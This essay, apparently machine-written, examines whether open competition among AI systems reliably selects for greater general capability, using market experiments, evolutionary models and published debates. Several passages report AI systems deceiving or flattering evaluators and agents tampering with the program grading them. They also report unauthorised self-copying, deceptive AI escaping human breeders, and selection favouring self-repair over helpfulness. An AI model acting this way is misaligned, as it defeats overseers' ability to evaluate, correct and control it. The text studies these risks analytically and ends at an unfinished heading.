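# Does Open Competition Among AI Systems Reliably Select for Greater General Capability?

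## The claim that competition makes AI more capable

AI systems and the companies that build them compete for users, money and computing power. Writers on the future of AI often assume that the more capable systems win this competition, that developers copy the winners and drop the losers, and that the general capability of AI therefore rises step by step and never falls. This assumption is the ratchet claim, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

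In December 2026, AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies. Four years ago they could barely write a coherent line of it, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies. The market is also crowded. In a single week of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and some Chinese developers all had new models on offer, Madison Mills reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026). Many copies of a popular model run at once.

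Prices differ and few customers need everything a system can do, so some may have reason to keep an older, less capable one. If prices were equal, the ratchet claim would seem almost self-evident, because a customer would have no reason to keep an old system when a new one did everything it did and more.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, is one example. Its AI agent, Fin, handles over two million customer conversations a week. Models from leading laboratories had always written Fin's answers, first versions of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that Intercom then switched to its own model, Apex 1.0, which is faster and far cheaper. On benchmarks that the company shared with VentureBeat, the small model resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%.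 The two-point lead is small, but Apex is so much cheaper that a tie would have been enough to favor it. GPT-5.4 can do a great many things that customer support doesn't require, and those abilities gave it no advantage here.

The case doesn't refute the ratchet claim, and partly fits it. Intercom made Apex by post-training, or further training, a model that had already learned language in general, so the narrow winner was built from a broader model. Apex has also kept improving. Fin credits Apex 2.0 with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than its predecessor, and a sister model for multi-step queries beats Claude Sonnet 5 at that work. These models are getting better at customer service, but whether that counts as a gain in general capability depends on how the term is defined.

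### Capability, niches and generalists

General capability is the ability to perform many different kinds of task well, or to learn to do so quickly. The definition covers breadth, peak performance and speed of learning, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had very high peak performance but no breadth. Another system might know little about a job on the first day but outperform an expert within a week. Examples of competition raising peak performance at a contested task are easy to find, and easy to mistake for examples of growing breadth.

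*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025), a paper on measuring models by having them play text games, describes the generally more capable agent as one that can withstand rivals in the rivals' own fields while "keeping an edge" in its own. By that standard, a frontier model (one of the most capable general models available at a given time) would have to withstand Fin in customer support and still win elsewhere. It is debatable whether losing by two points counts as withstanding a rival.

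A niche is a set of tasks, customers or resources that can sustain a type of system or organism, such as Fin's support queue. A generalist does passably or well in many niches, and a specialist does well in few. In an interview reported in Adam Mills's *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (2026), Shane Eleniak, product chief at the broadband technology company Calix, compared the choice between them to hiring a mechanic. One candidate is a gifted generalist with access to the manuals, and the other has trained to diagnose and repair the particular fault. Eleniak, whose company is building specialised AI, would hire the specialist.

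### Copies, lineages and companies

Competition is open when many AI systems or their makers are rivals and no single body decides who wins. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge separates futures in which one AI controls everything from those in which several or many hold roughly equal power. Millidge further distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few systems from a "fully diluted" world with almost endless numbers of them. The ratchet claim does not apply to a world with one AI, because that AI has no rivals. It could hold in an oligopoly and fail in a diluted world, or the reverse.

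Which of these the present resembles depends on which competitors one counts, and there are at least three kinds. Running copies of a system compete for tasks. Lineages, meaning lines of descent such as a series of models derived from one another, also compete. Companies compete for customers and capital. The market for frontier models looks like an oligopoly at the level of companies, but at the level of copies it is already closer to the diluted world. Software is also far easier to copy than people are. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI and institutions, points out that many organisations can adopt a successful algorithm at once, whereas promoting an employee fills one of a limited number of posts.

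*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these levels can differ. In each run, twenty agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

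After 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that punished errors but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. No agent learned anything, since none had a memory or received feedback on its performance. The population changed because some lineages of prompts spread and others died out. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, since every agent in both markets, successful or not, was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

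Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens competition between AI companies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, yet each does better by pressing on. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," said Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Gao's warning is good evidence that companies feel pressure to build stronger models, but much weaker evidence about what happens among the copies once they are on sale, where a company may win by offering something small and cheap.

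### The argument in four premises

The ratchet claim is the conclusion of an argument that its users seldom write out. It needs something like the following premises:

1. Competition among AI systems is a selection process. The make-up of the population changes because people or programs copy or keep some heritable types more than others.
2. General capability raises a type's success in that process.
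3. The benefit of more capability keeps exceeding its cost.
4. The population keeps the gains it has made.

It is disputed whether the first premise is true in the biological sense. *The Selfish Machine*, among other works, stresses how much intelligent planning goes into AI development. The weaker claim that competition changes which systems are common is harder to deny.

The premise that capability raises success concerns fitness, the rate at which a type spreads or persists. Fitness need not rise with capability. It did not in the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where accurate agents wrote out more of their working, paid for the extra tokens, and went bankrupt. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the study, so a market that priced only tokens also lowered accuracy. In a control group, where removals were random, accuracy drifted up to 67%,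 though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The experiment is limited, however, because selection changed only the ability that the agents displayed. The underlying model could do the sums just as well at the end as at the beginning.

A more favourable case for the premise appears in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). One of its models describes each AI program by a pair of coordinates, *(c, d)*. The coordinate *c* stands for the underlying system, which determines how useful the program really is, and *d* stands for its strategy for deceiving whoever evaluates it. The two vary independently, and a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from each:

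*fitness(c, d) = value of capability(c) + value of deception(d)*

Evolution in this model improves both capability and skill at fooling the judges, but the model's assumptions guarantee that capability is rewarded. If the two shared a limited supply of computing power, a gain in deception could reduce usefulness.

The premise about cost concerns the next increment of capability. A system can be worth a hundred times what it costs to run and still not be worth making slightly better, if the improvement costs more than it brings in. Running cost matters more here than the one-time cost of building the system, because it recurs with every task a copy performs. Millidge makes the biological version of this point in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no "uber-plankton" has displaced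 the rest, partly because an organism has limited energy, and what it uses for one ability is unavailable for others.

Intercom's switch from Claude Sonnet to Apex is a small counterexample to the claim that competition preserves gains in general capability. The program that answers Fin's customers became much narrower, but it resolved more issues. The frontier models still existed after the switch. A niche can lose general capability while the population as a whole retains it, and for the same reason the most capable system may keep improving while the typical system becomes narrower. AI "getting more capable" may refer to either the best system or the typical one, and we can conclude little about one from evidence about the other.

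The word "reliably" makes the claim even harder to support, because the result must hold across most plausible conditions, whether computing is cheap or expensive, tasks are stable or changing, and rivals are few or many. If each premise held in nine out of ten such settings, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about two-thirds of them. Even if the argument fails, AI could still improve, because capability can rise for reasons that have little to do with selection, such as a company's determination to build the most general system it can.

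### Who makes the claim

The plainest statement of this claim comes from *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay mainly argues against the idea that a very intelligent AI could keep any goal, however trivial. It also contrasts intelligence with local adaptations like claws and shells, which may provide fitness in one niche, whereas "intelligence is fitness across niches". It acknowledges that its argument would be weakened if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. A commenter replied that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so closely. If small programs can reproduce using almost no resources and copy useful tricks from one another, the commenter wrote, they might beat very clever agents by being "fast, numerous, and varied".

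The essay supports the claim that competition makes AI more capable mainly by analogy. A system with an ability that helps in every niche won't necessarily win in every niche, because in each one it has to beat a rival with less overhead.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the claim by analogy with biology. It borrows the idea of escalation from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who holds that competition between predators and prey drives both toward higher power. It likens simple chatbots to organisms that live without oxygen and says they "cannot compete with agentic systems", which plan, use tools and keep track of what they have done. The paper calls this comparison a conceptual lens, not a tested claim. Its list of pressures on AI agents also includes one toward efficiency, because agents that finish a task with fewer tokens are more widely used. *What General Intelligence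 Requires* (2026) credits the generality of human thought to selection amid scarcity, danger and social competition, but leaves open whether artificial systems could become general in the same way. That caution is sensible, because the human case shows that a species can become very general under competition but gives little indication of how often this happens.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published the best-known argument about natural selection and AI in 2023, but its subject is selfishness. Evolution needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of these conditions. He expects companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to hand over more decisions to AI and relax their safeguards, which will leave selection less constrained. Because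 selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he argues, the most influential AIs will probably be those that spread themselves at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Hendrycks does expect AI to surpass humans, and in one of the paper's illustrative stories, companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. But he does not try to prove that competition favours ever greater generality. He lists efficiency and simplicity alongside accuracy among the properties that help a system spread, and he expects groups of specialised agents to do well.

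In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions through verbal argument in a field where "an actual model" would be very useful. Cowen wanted a model in which people, at least for a while, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. Cowen also wanted it to include the principal-agent contract, which economists use to describe how an employer sets terms so that a worker with their own interests still does the job. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which is itself a form of selection.

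Cowen was writing about ruthlessness, but the demand applies equally to capability. Cowen's example of AI that pleases people is GPT-4, which users preferred to GPT-3.5 and which was also more capable. But an AI can please people without being more capable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that AI is selected for its usefulness to human users, and concludes that this selection favours sycophancy, a slavish eagerness to please.

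Modellers have since met part of the request. Besides the mathematical theory with its deceptive programs, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adapts an existing model of evolution under environmental risk to two interacting populations. An AI lineage that serves human interests reproduces less in the short term, but humans can make up for this by restoring failed systems or giving extra resources to those whose behaviour they like. If people target these rewards too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment with human interests at all. This is close to a mathematical version of Cowen's first ingredient. However, the trait under selection is alignment, and the ratchet claim still needs a similar model for breadth of ability that includes the disadvantages of breadth.

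A model of selection can explain the future only if selection shapes it. *Intelligence or Evolution?*, by the AI alignment researcher Ramana Kumar, contrasts two high-level explanations of how things will turn out. Under "intelligence", someone wanted the outcome and was capable enough to bring it about. Under "evolution", nobody was trying to produce the outcome, but selective forces favoured it anyway. Kumar is highly uncertain which will prove the better explanation. A reader asked how evolution in this sense differed from a market, which selects through the choices of intelligent buyers and so looks at first like a mixture of the two. Kumar answered that evolution was meant to include markets, and that the real contrast was with a unified actor getting what it wants.

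The AI industry is a mixture of the same kind. Customers choose among models, and a few companies decide which models to offer. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that a security breach had forced the company to pause training its models. Enough decisions to pause could halt the rise in general capability if that rise comes mostly from intelligence in Kumar's sense, but if it comes mostly from evolution, a pause at one company mainly benefits its competitors.

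## Whether competition among AI systems is natural selection

Natural selection needs only variation, heredity and differences in how often variants are copied. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. They can be met even when a person decides which animals breed. If AI systems meet them, the first premise of the ratchet claim is true in at least a minimal sense.

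Successive model releases loosely meet the conditions for natural selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each fully trained model as an organism. It classes the adjustments inside a single training run as development, since they change one model and not the make-up of the population. A new model may inherit its predecessor's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or only its architecture, dataset or training recipe. Developers then deploy some models widely and abandon others. However, the paper equates fitness with performance on benchmarks covering many tasks. That would make the ratchet claim's second premise true by definition, because a model that did more things well would count as fitter even if nobody used it.

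Heredity is much stronger in fine-tuned models, which start from a complete copy of a parent's weights and usually keep most of its abilities. Intercom's Apex is one example. Developers can also merge two models, so the new model has two parents, or train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on abilities without passing on weights.

Running agents are the doubtful case. Selection needs variation, and copying alone produces identical agents. Agents begin to vary when they rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools, but their descendants can't inherit those changes if they vanish at the end of a job. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators check whether an agent system has five properties: it can create new instances, its changes persist, it has some means of varying, something selects among the variants, and it can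 reach the outside world through channels such as browsers and cloud accounts. Their test question is "Can this system become a lineage?" A highly capable agent could fail this test while a much less capable one passes.

### The Price equation

A population that meets Lewontin's conditions will tend to change, but it won't necessarily become more capable. To work out whether it will, we need the Price equation, which splits the change in any trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

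Take a population of AI systems made up of several lineages. Lineage *i* has a share *xᵢ* of all running copies, a capability *zᵢ*, and a growth factor *fᵢ*, the number of copies in the next round for each copy in this one. The growth factor is the lineage's fitness. Let *F* be the average growth factor across the population, with each lineage weighted by its share. After one round, the lineage's new share is

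*xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / F*

A lineage that grows faster than average gains share, and one that grows more slowly loses it. If the new copies have capability *zᵢ′*, which may differ from their parents', then subtracting the old average from the new one gives

*change in mean capability = Σ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ) zᵢ + Σ xᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)*

Substituting the formula for the new shares turns the first sum into *Σ xᵢ (fᵢ − F) zᵢ / F*. The numerator is the covariance of growth and capability, a measure of whether the two tend to go together. The result is the Price equation:

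*change in mean capability = Cov(f, z) / F + Σ xᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)*

Its two parts are the selection term and the transmission term. The selection term is positive if more capable lineages grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. The transmission term measures how far descendants differ from their parents, for whatever reason.

A hypothetical market with three lineages of AI systems illustrates this. One is cheap and simple, one is middling, and one is highly capable, but few customers want to pay for it. For now, we assume that every copy is exactly as capable as its parent, so the transmission term is zero.

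| Lineage | Capability | Share before | Growth factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.546 |
| Middling | 5 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.303 |
| Highly capable | 9 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.151 |

Mean capability begins at 4.3 and mean growth is 1.19. Dividing the covariance of growth and capability, about −0.397, by mean growth gives a change of about −0.33, so one round of competition lowers mean capability to about 3.97. If nothing else changed, the simple lineage would eventually make up the whole population and mean capability would fall to 2.

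If the highly capable lineage instead grows by a factor of 1.6, mean capability rises to about 4.5 in one round, and this lineage eventually takes over. Mean capability would hold steady if the lineage grew by a factor of about 1.32. If it only matched the simple lineage's 1.3, mean capability would fall slightly, because the middling lineage, which is also more capable than average, is losing share.

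The population in the table does become fitter, with its mean growth factor rising from 1.19 to about 1.21. This is an instance of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness. Without mutation, mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, so it never falls. The theorem guarantees nothing about any other trait. Selection raises whatever correlates with fitness, which here is simplicity.

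The transmission term matters at least as much for AI. In the first version of the market, the capable lineage shrinks. If developers there make every descendant half a point more capable than its parent without changing how fast it spreads, mean capability ends the round at about 4.47, higher than it began, although selection pushed it down throughout. The rise in AI capability over the past few years is therefore weak evidence that competition selects for capability, because the same rise could come from engineers improving every product line, including the ones that lose customers.

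### Breeders and ecosystems

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI selfish. They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but don't think this establishes much. They borrow from Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. The more that intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles the standard Darwinian case. Today's AI is domesticated, in their view, because people with foresight choose which systems to copy, based on traits such as obedience. But they grant that AIs that had "gone feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

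Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), using different terms. Under breeder selection, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Under ecosystem selection, success depends on what spreads in an open environment, and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication under ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

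Three researchers disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how safe it is for people to breed AI as farmers breed cattle and maize. Farmers selected traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals or crops. The three researchers expect people to breed AI for cognitive capacity, which could help it deceive its breeders and escape, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

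Boudry replied in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 2026), a condensed commentary in PNAS that July, and a fuller essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, Boudry points out that chess programs have grown stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step toward open-ended evolution. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. But the tests are SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming problems that people chose, so people still decide what counts as success.

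Müller and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that when anyone can download and modify a model, its fitness depends on a crowd of users, hobbyists and competitors, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that selection by a crowd is still breeding. Thousands of people, many of them hardly aware of what they were doing, produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Dogs diverged in many directions because these people wanted different things.

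Boudry makes this point about selfishness, but it is at least as much of a problem for the ratchet claim. Greyhounds and sheepdogs come from the same open competition for human favour, and neither is a step toward a dog that is good at everything. If one customer wants fast transcription and another wants proofs, both can get what they want without either selecting for broad capability.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge a complicated AI only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that a deceptive system could use its influence over people to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and so move from the breeder case to the ecosystem case. They cite studies in which AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation. Since the stakes are so high, they want regulators to act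 before the danger is obvious.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that selecting AI systems by their outward behaviour is still breeding, since breeders judged dogs that way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He adds that an AI that appears to deceive someone is not deceptive in the biologist's sense unless success at deceiving makes it spread, and he sees no such feedback for models already on sale. That seems too strong, because a chatbot that flatters its users may keep more of them, and its developer may well carry the trait over into the next version. But users choose whether to stay and developers choose which traits to keep, so this is still a rather careless form of breeding.

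Boudry's argument describes the present market better, since nearly every AI system in use runs because somebody pays for it. But the ratchet claim about capability is more plausible if AI stays domesticated, a point neither side dwells on. Breeders may select for cognitive capacity because they want it, as Müller and colleagues expect. In an open ecosystem, nobody chooses which traits to select for, and the programs that spread are whichever ones get copied. These need not be intelligent. The Hungarian centre's own example of a dangerous organism is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

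Imperfect attempts to stamp out escaped programs would add another selection pressure, favouring those best at evading capture, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Evasion might require general intelligence, or it might require small size and many copies. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails, because their ancestors' breeding limits what they can become. An escaped AI would likewise start with the abilities its makers gave it, but the theory doesn't imply that its descendants would keep the ones that didn't help them spread.

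### AI systems that design their successors

So far the designers have been human. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London considers what happens when each AI system designs the next. In biology, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, and most do harm. Even then the fittest type need not win. Harris gives the example of "survival of the flattest", in which offspring of parents on a tall, narrow fitness peak tend to be much less fit, while offspring of parents on a lower, broader peak stay fairly fit. With two dimensions of variation and mutations as wide as the peak, a population on the tall peak grows at only about 38% of the rate at its summit. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

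An AI that designs its successor may change almost everything at once, and its descendants are very unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the landscape of hills with a tree that branches in only one direction. Each point on the tree is a program, and each branch has a probability that the program will propose that successor. People cannot control what a program proposes, but they control how much computing power its proposals receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

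Fitness need not rise on such a tree. Suppose the tree has no forks, so each program has only one possible successor. If each program designs a successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero. Selection can't prevent this because there is never a second candidate to choose. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire decline.

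Where the tree does fork, a program's own fitness matters less than that of its distant descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of a program's descendants. It is a geometric mean, so bad generations lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. Suppose one program's descendants have average fitness 1 in even generations and 4 in odd ones. The ordinary average is 2.5, but the lineage exponent is the square root of 1 × 4, which is 2. A rival lineage with a constant average fitness of 2.2 will outgrow them.

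A program's exponent, the long-run growth rate of its lineage, already reflects its best lines of descent, so no descendant can have a higher one. If these rates settle down, branches with exponents below the original ancestor's eventually shrink to a negligible share. A system that is mediocre at its own work could therefore found the dominant lineage if it is good at designing systems that people want to run. This rewards skill at AI design, which may or may not come with broad capability.

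To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking (eta-locking). Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, one whose descendants are all identical to it. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program attains or approaches. This happens because whenever a very fit program appears, some of its offspring are locked at that fitness and keep multiplying at the same rate, regardless of how fit their unlocked siblings are. The locked lines closest to the maximum therefore outgrow all the others.

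A weaker condition, that each program has a chance η of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees much less. Average fitness can fluctuate forever, though its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum, or a tenth of the maximum if η is 0.1. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking fails to eliminate unfit programs, because a new program may be so successful that it swamps all the older locked copies, while most of its own offspring are useless.

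Locking comes closest, of the mechanisms in this literature, to preventing a population from losing earlier gains. It is easier with software than with animals, because a developer can store a model's weights and run exactly the same model ten years later, which no cattle breeder can do with a bull. But a program in Harris's model has a fixed fitness, whereas a stored model in a real market keeps its abilities and may still lose its customers once something cheaper arrives. Locking also preserves fitness rather than capability, so it would hold a population at a low level of capability just as firmly if that were the level people paid for.

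The same result explains why deception evolves alongside capability when evaluators reward both. If usefulness can add up to 10 units to a program's fitness and deception up to 3, a locked population converges to the highest total, 13, which requires the most of both. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judges. Programs would then gain nothing by misleading people, but they might still find ways to score well without being useful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites an example from a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which some 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

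### Dependence on people and the speed of adaptation

Harris assumes that people will keep deciding who gets computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, examines what happens as AI comes to need people less. Their unit is the AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In most generations, an instance can either spend all its resources on its own replication or spend a fraction *c* of them on a service to humans. With probability *p*, however, a shock such as a hardware failure hits every instance at once and leaves them all needing repair. If people repair the helpful instances first, helping people serves as insurance against these shocks.

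When repairs are the only reward and people always recognise the helpful instances, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*helpful share = p/c − (1 − p) × a*

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. Here *a* is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. Take a shock probability of 2% and a cost of 10%. A lineage that can't repair itself at all will be helpful a fifth of the time. Once it can do about a fifth of what people can, selection favours no helpfulness whatsoever.

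AI systems' dependence on people can weaken in two ways. A lineage may start using resources to repair itself, and once this yields more protection per unit of resources than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from favouring help to favouring self-repair. Or the AI population may grow until each system's share of the limited human help is too small to matter. People can also compel good behaviour by restricting the systems that misbehave, but once the restrictions end, the behaviour erodes unless its benefits to the systems outweigh its burdens.

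This reasoning is about alignment, but some of it carries over to capability. A trait that puts a lineage at a disadvantage in good times can still spread if it protects the lineage in bad times, because growth compounds and a single collapse can undo many good years. A general system that costs more to run every day might survive a sudden change in demand that ruined a specialized one. The benefit must also go to the lineage that bears the disadvantage. If rivals quickly copy a developer's expensive new ability, the developer has the same problem as a helpful AI lineage whose rivals share the rewards. And if capability is high only because people insist on it, it may not stay high once they stop insisting.

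The formula itself does not apply to AI systems, because it describes a trait that is only a disadvantage in normal times, whereas a capable system often earns more in exactly those times. The model also does not measure how capable an instance is. It counts a large AI model as several instances, so replacing one large AI model with a dozen small ones that use the same computing power would leave the population size unchanged.

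A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares how quickly a population adjusts to a changed environment under three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed and better-adapted types slowly become more common. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best, and decide how many to try.

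The measure is growth regret, the growth a population loses by behaving suboptimally. In each generation, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds. If the first succeeds in 80% of generations, a lineage does best in the long run when 80% of its members choose it, because a lineage whose members all made the same choice would eventually die out. A lineage that splits evenly grows about 18% less per generation, on a compounded average, than one that splits 80 to 20.

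Selection alone can be very slow to close such a gap, because a rare type has to multiply first. A type that starts as one in a thousand and grows 10% faster than the rest each generation takes about 72 generations to reach half the population. If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, that is 18 to 72 years. Market shares can shift much faster than this, but so can the products, as developers copy one another and improve their designs.

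Lo and Zhao find that when learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Trying more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from ten to a thousand only triples it. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. As an example of search on this scale, the paper opens with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents, sharing intermediate findings, reached the resolution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

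If the test that guides the search is wrong, more search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so it can correct the mistake, but perhaps only after a long delay. The behaviour in this model is a choice between two actions, so the model can't be used to estimate how quickly general capability would rise or fall. The problem of a wrong test does apply to capability, though. Where developers test their systems on a narrow set of tasks and count the resources used by every answer, faster search will discard unused abilities sooner, provided those abilities take resources to keep.

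## When added capability repays its cost

The ratchet claim's third premise is that the benefit of more capability keeps exceeding its cost. Whether that is true depends mostly on how fast the benefit tapers off. A very small model shows why:

*W(c) = a ln(1 + c) − kc*

Here *W* is fitness, *c* is capability, *a* measures how richly the surroundings reward capability, *k* is the cost of each unit of it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. If *a* is 10, a little more capability is worth 10 per unit to a system that has none, 2 per unit to a system at level 4, and only 1 per unit to a system at level 9. When each unit costs 1, it pays to keep adding capability up to level 9 and no further. In general, the slope of the fitness curve is *a/(1 + c) − k*, which reaches zero at the best level,

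*c\* = a/k − 1*

If *k* is larger than *a*, even the first unit isn't worth having and the best level is zero.

| Cost per unit (*k*) | Best level (*c\**) | Total spent on capability | Fitness at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Selection in this model pushes capability toward the best level from both above and below. At a cost of 1 per unit, the best level is 9. A system at level 19 has a fitness of about 11.0, well below that of a system at level 9 and also lower than the roughly 12.1 of a system at level 4. A population at level 19 would therefore lose capability until it reached level 9.

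A steady fall in the price of computing would raise the level at which added capability stops repaying its cost, but it would not remove that limit. Each time the cost halves, the best level slightly more than doubles, so capability in the population would rise year after year. The rise would last only as long as the cost kept falling or the rewards kept growing. Unlike a ratchet, it could also reverse. If a chip shortage doubled the cost again, the best level would fall from 19 back to 9.

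### Races for a single prize

There is a best level of capability because each added unit brings less benefit than the last. If benefit grew in direct proportion to capability, and each unit's benefit outweighed the resources it required, more capability would always be better. The same is true if added capability requires no resources.

Rivalry can also remove the point at which a company would stop adding capability. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the more capable system, and each unit of capability costs 1 whether or not its owner wins. If both are at level 9, each can expect half the prize minus its costs, or 41. A company that moves to 9.1 while its rival stays at 9 wins the whole prize and earns 90.9 after costs. Its rival then has the same reason to move to 9.2. At every level below 100, each company gains by going slightly higher than the other,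 even though both would have earned more by stopping at 9, and more still by stopping at 1.

At 100 the winner's costs use up the whole prize, and the loser would have done better to spend nothing. If the loser drops out, the winner can cut back to almost nothing too, which gives the loser a reason to return. Economists call this an all-pay auction. There is no level at which both companies would want to stay, but there is a ceiling, and companies have reason to move down as well as up.

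How much of the AI industry works like this is an empirical question. Two trading programs competing for the same mispriced share come close, since the slower one gets nothing. Customer support is very different, because an agent that resolves slightly fewer queries than the best one still resolves most of them, and its owner still gets paid.

### Paying for the last three points

A buyer choosing between two models faces the same calculation in dollars. Suppose a small model completes a task correctly 95% of the time and costs $0.01 per attempt, while a large one succeeds 98% of the time and costs $0.10. If a success is worth *V* dollars and a failure is worth nothing, the small model yields an average of *0.95V − 0.01* per attempt and the large one *0.98V − 0.10*. The large model is the better choice only if *0.03V* exceeds the extra $0.09 it costs, so a success must be worth more than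 $3. On a $1 task, the small model yields $0.94 and the large one $0.88. On a $10 task, the small model yields $9.49 and the large one $9.70.

If failures do damage, *V* has to include the cost of that damage. A task worth $1 when it succeeds may cost $4 to clean up when it fails. The difference between success and failure is then $5, which is enough to justify the large model.

Improvements to the small model make the large one worth buying for fewer tasks. If the small model's success rate rises to 97% at the same price, the large model offers only one more success per hundred tasks for its extra nine cents, and the threshold rises from $3 to $9. Buyers with $5 tasks would then switch to the less capable model, even though the large one is no worse than before.

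Long jobs, by contrast, strengthen the case for the large model. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and mistakes can't be caught and repaired. A 95% success rate per step gives only about an 8% chance of finishing the job, while a 98% rate gives about 36%. If the buyer pays for every step, the large model costs $4.50 more per job and is worth the extra money once the finished job is worth about $16, or roughly 31 cents a step. That is about a tenth of the threshold for a single task. This seems to me the best theoretical reason to expect demand for ever more capable systems, because small improvements per step greatly raise the chance of finishing a long job. The argument is weaker where a cheap check can catch errors along the way.

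### Intelligence at a price

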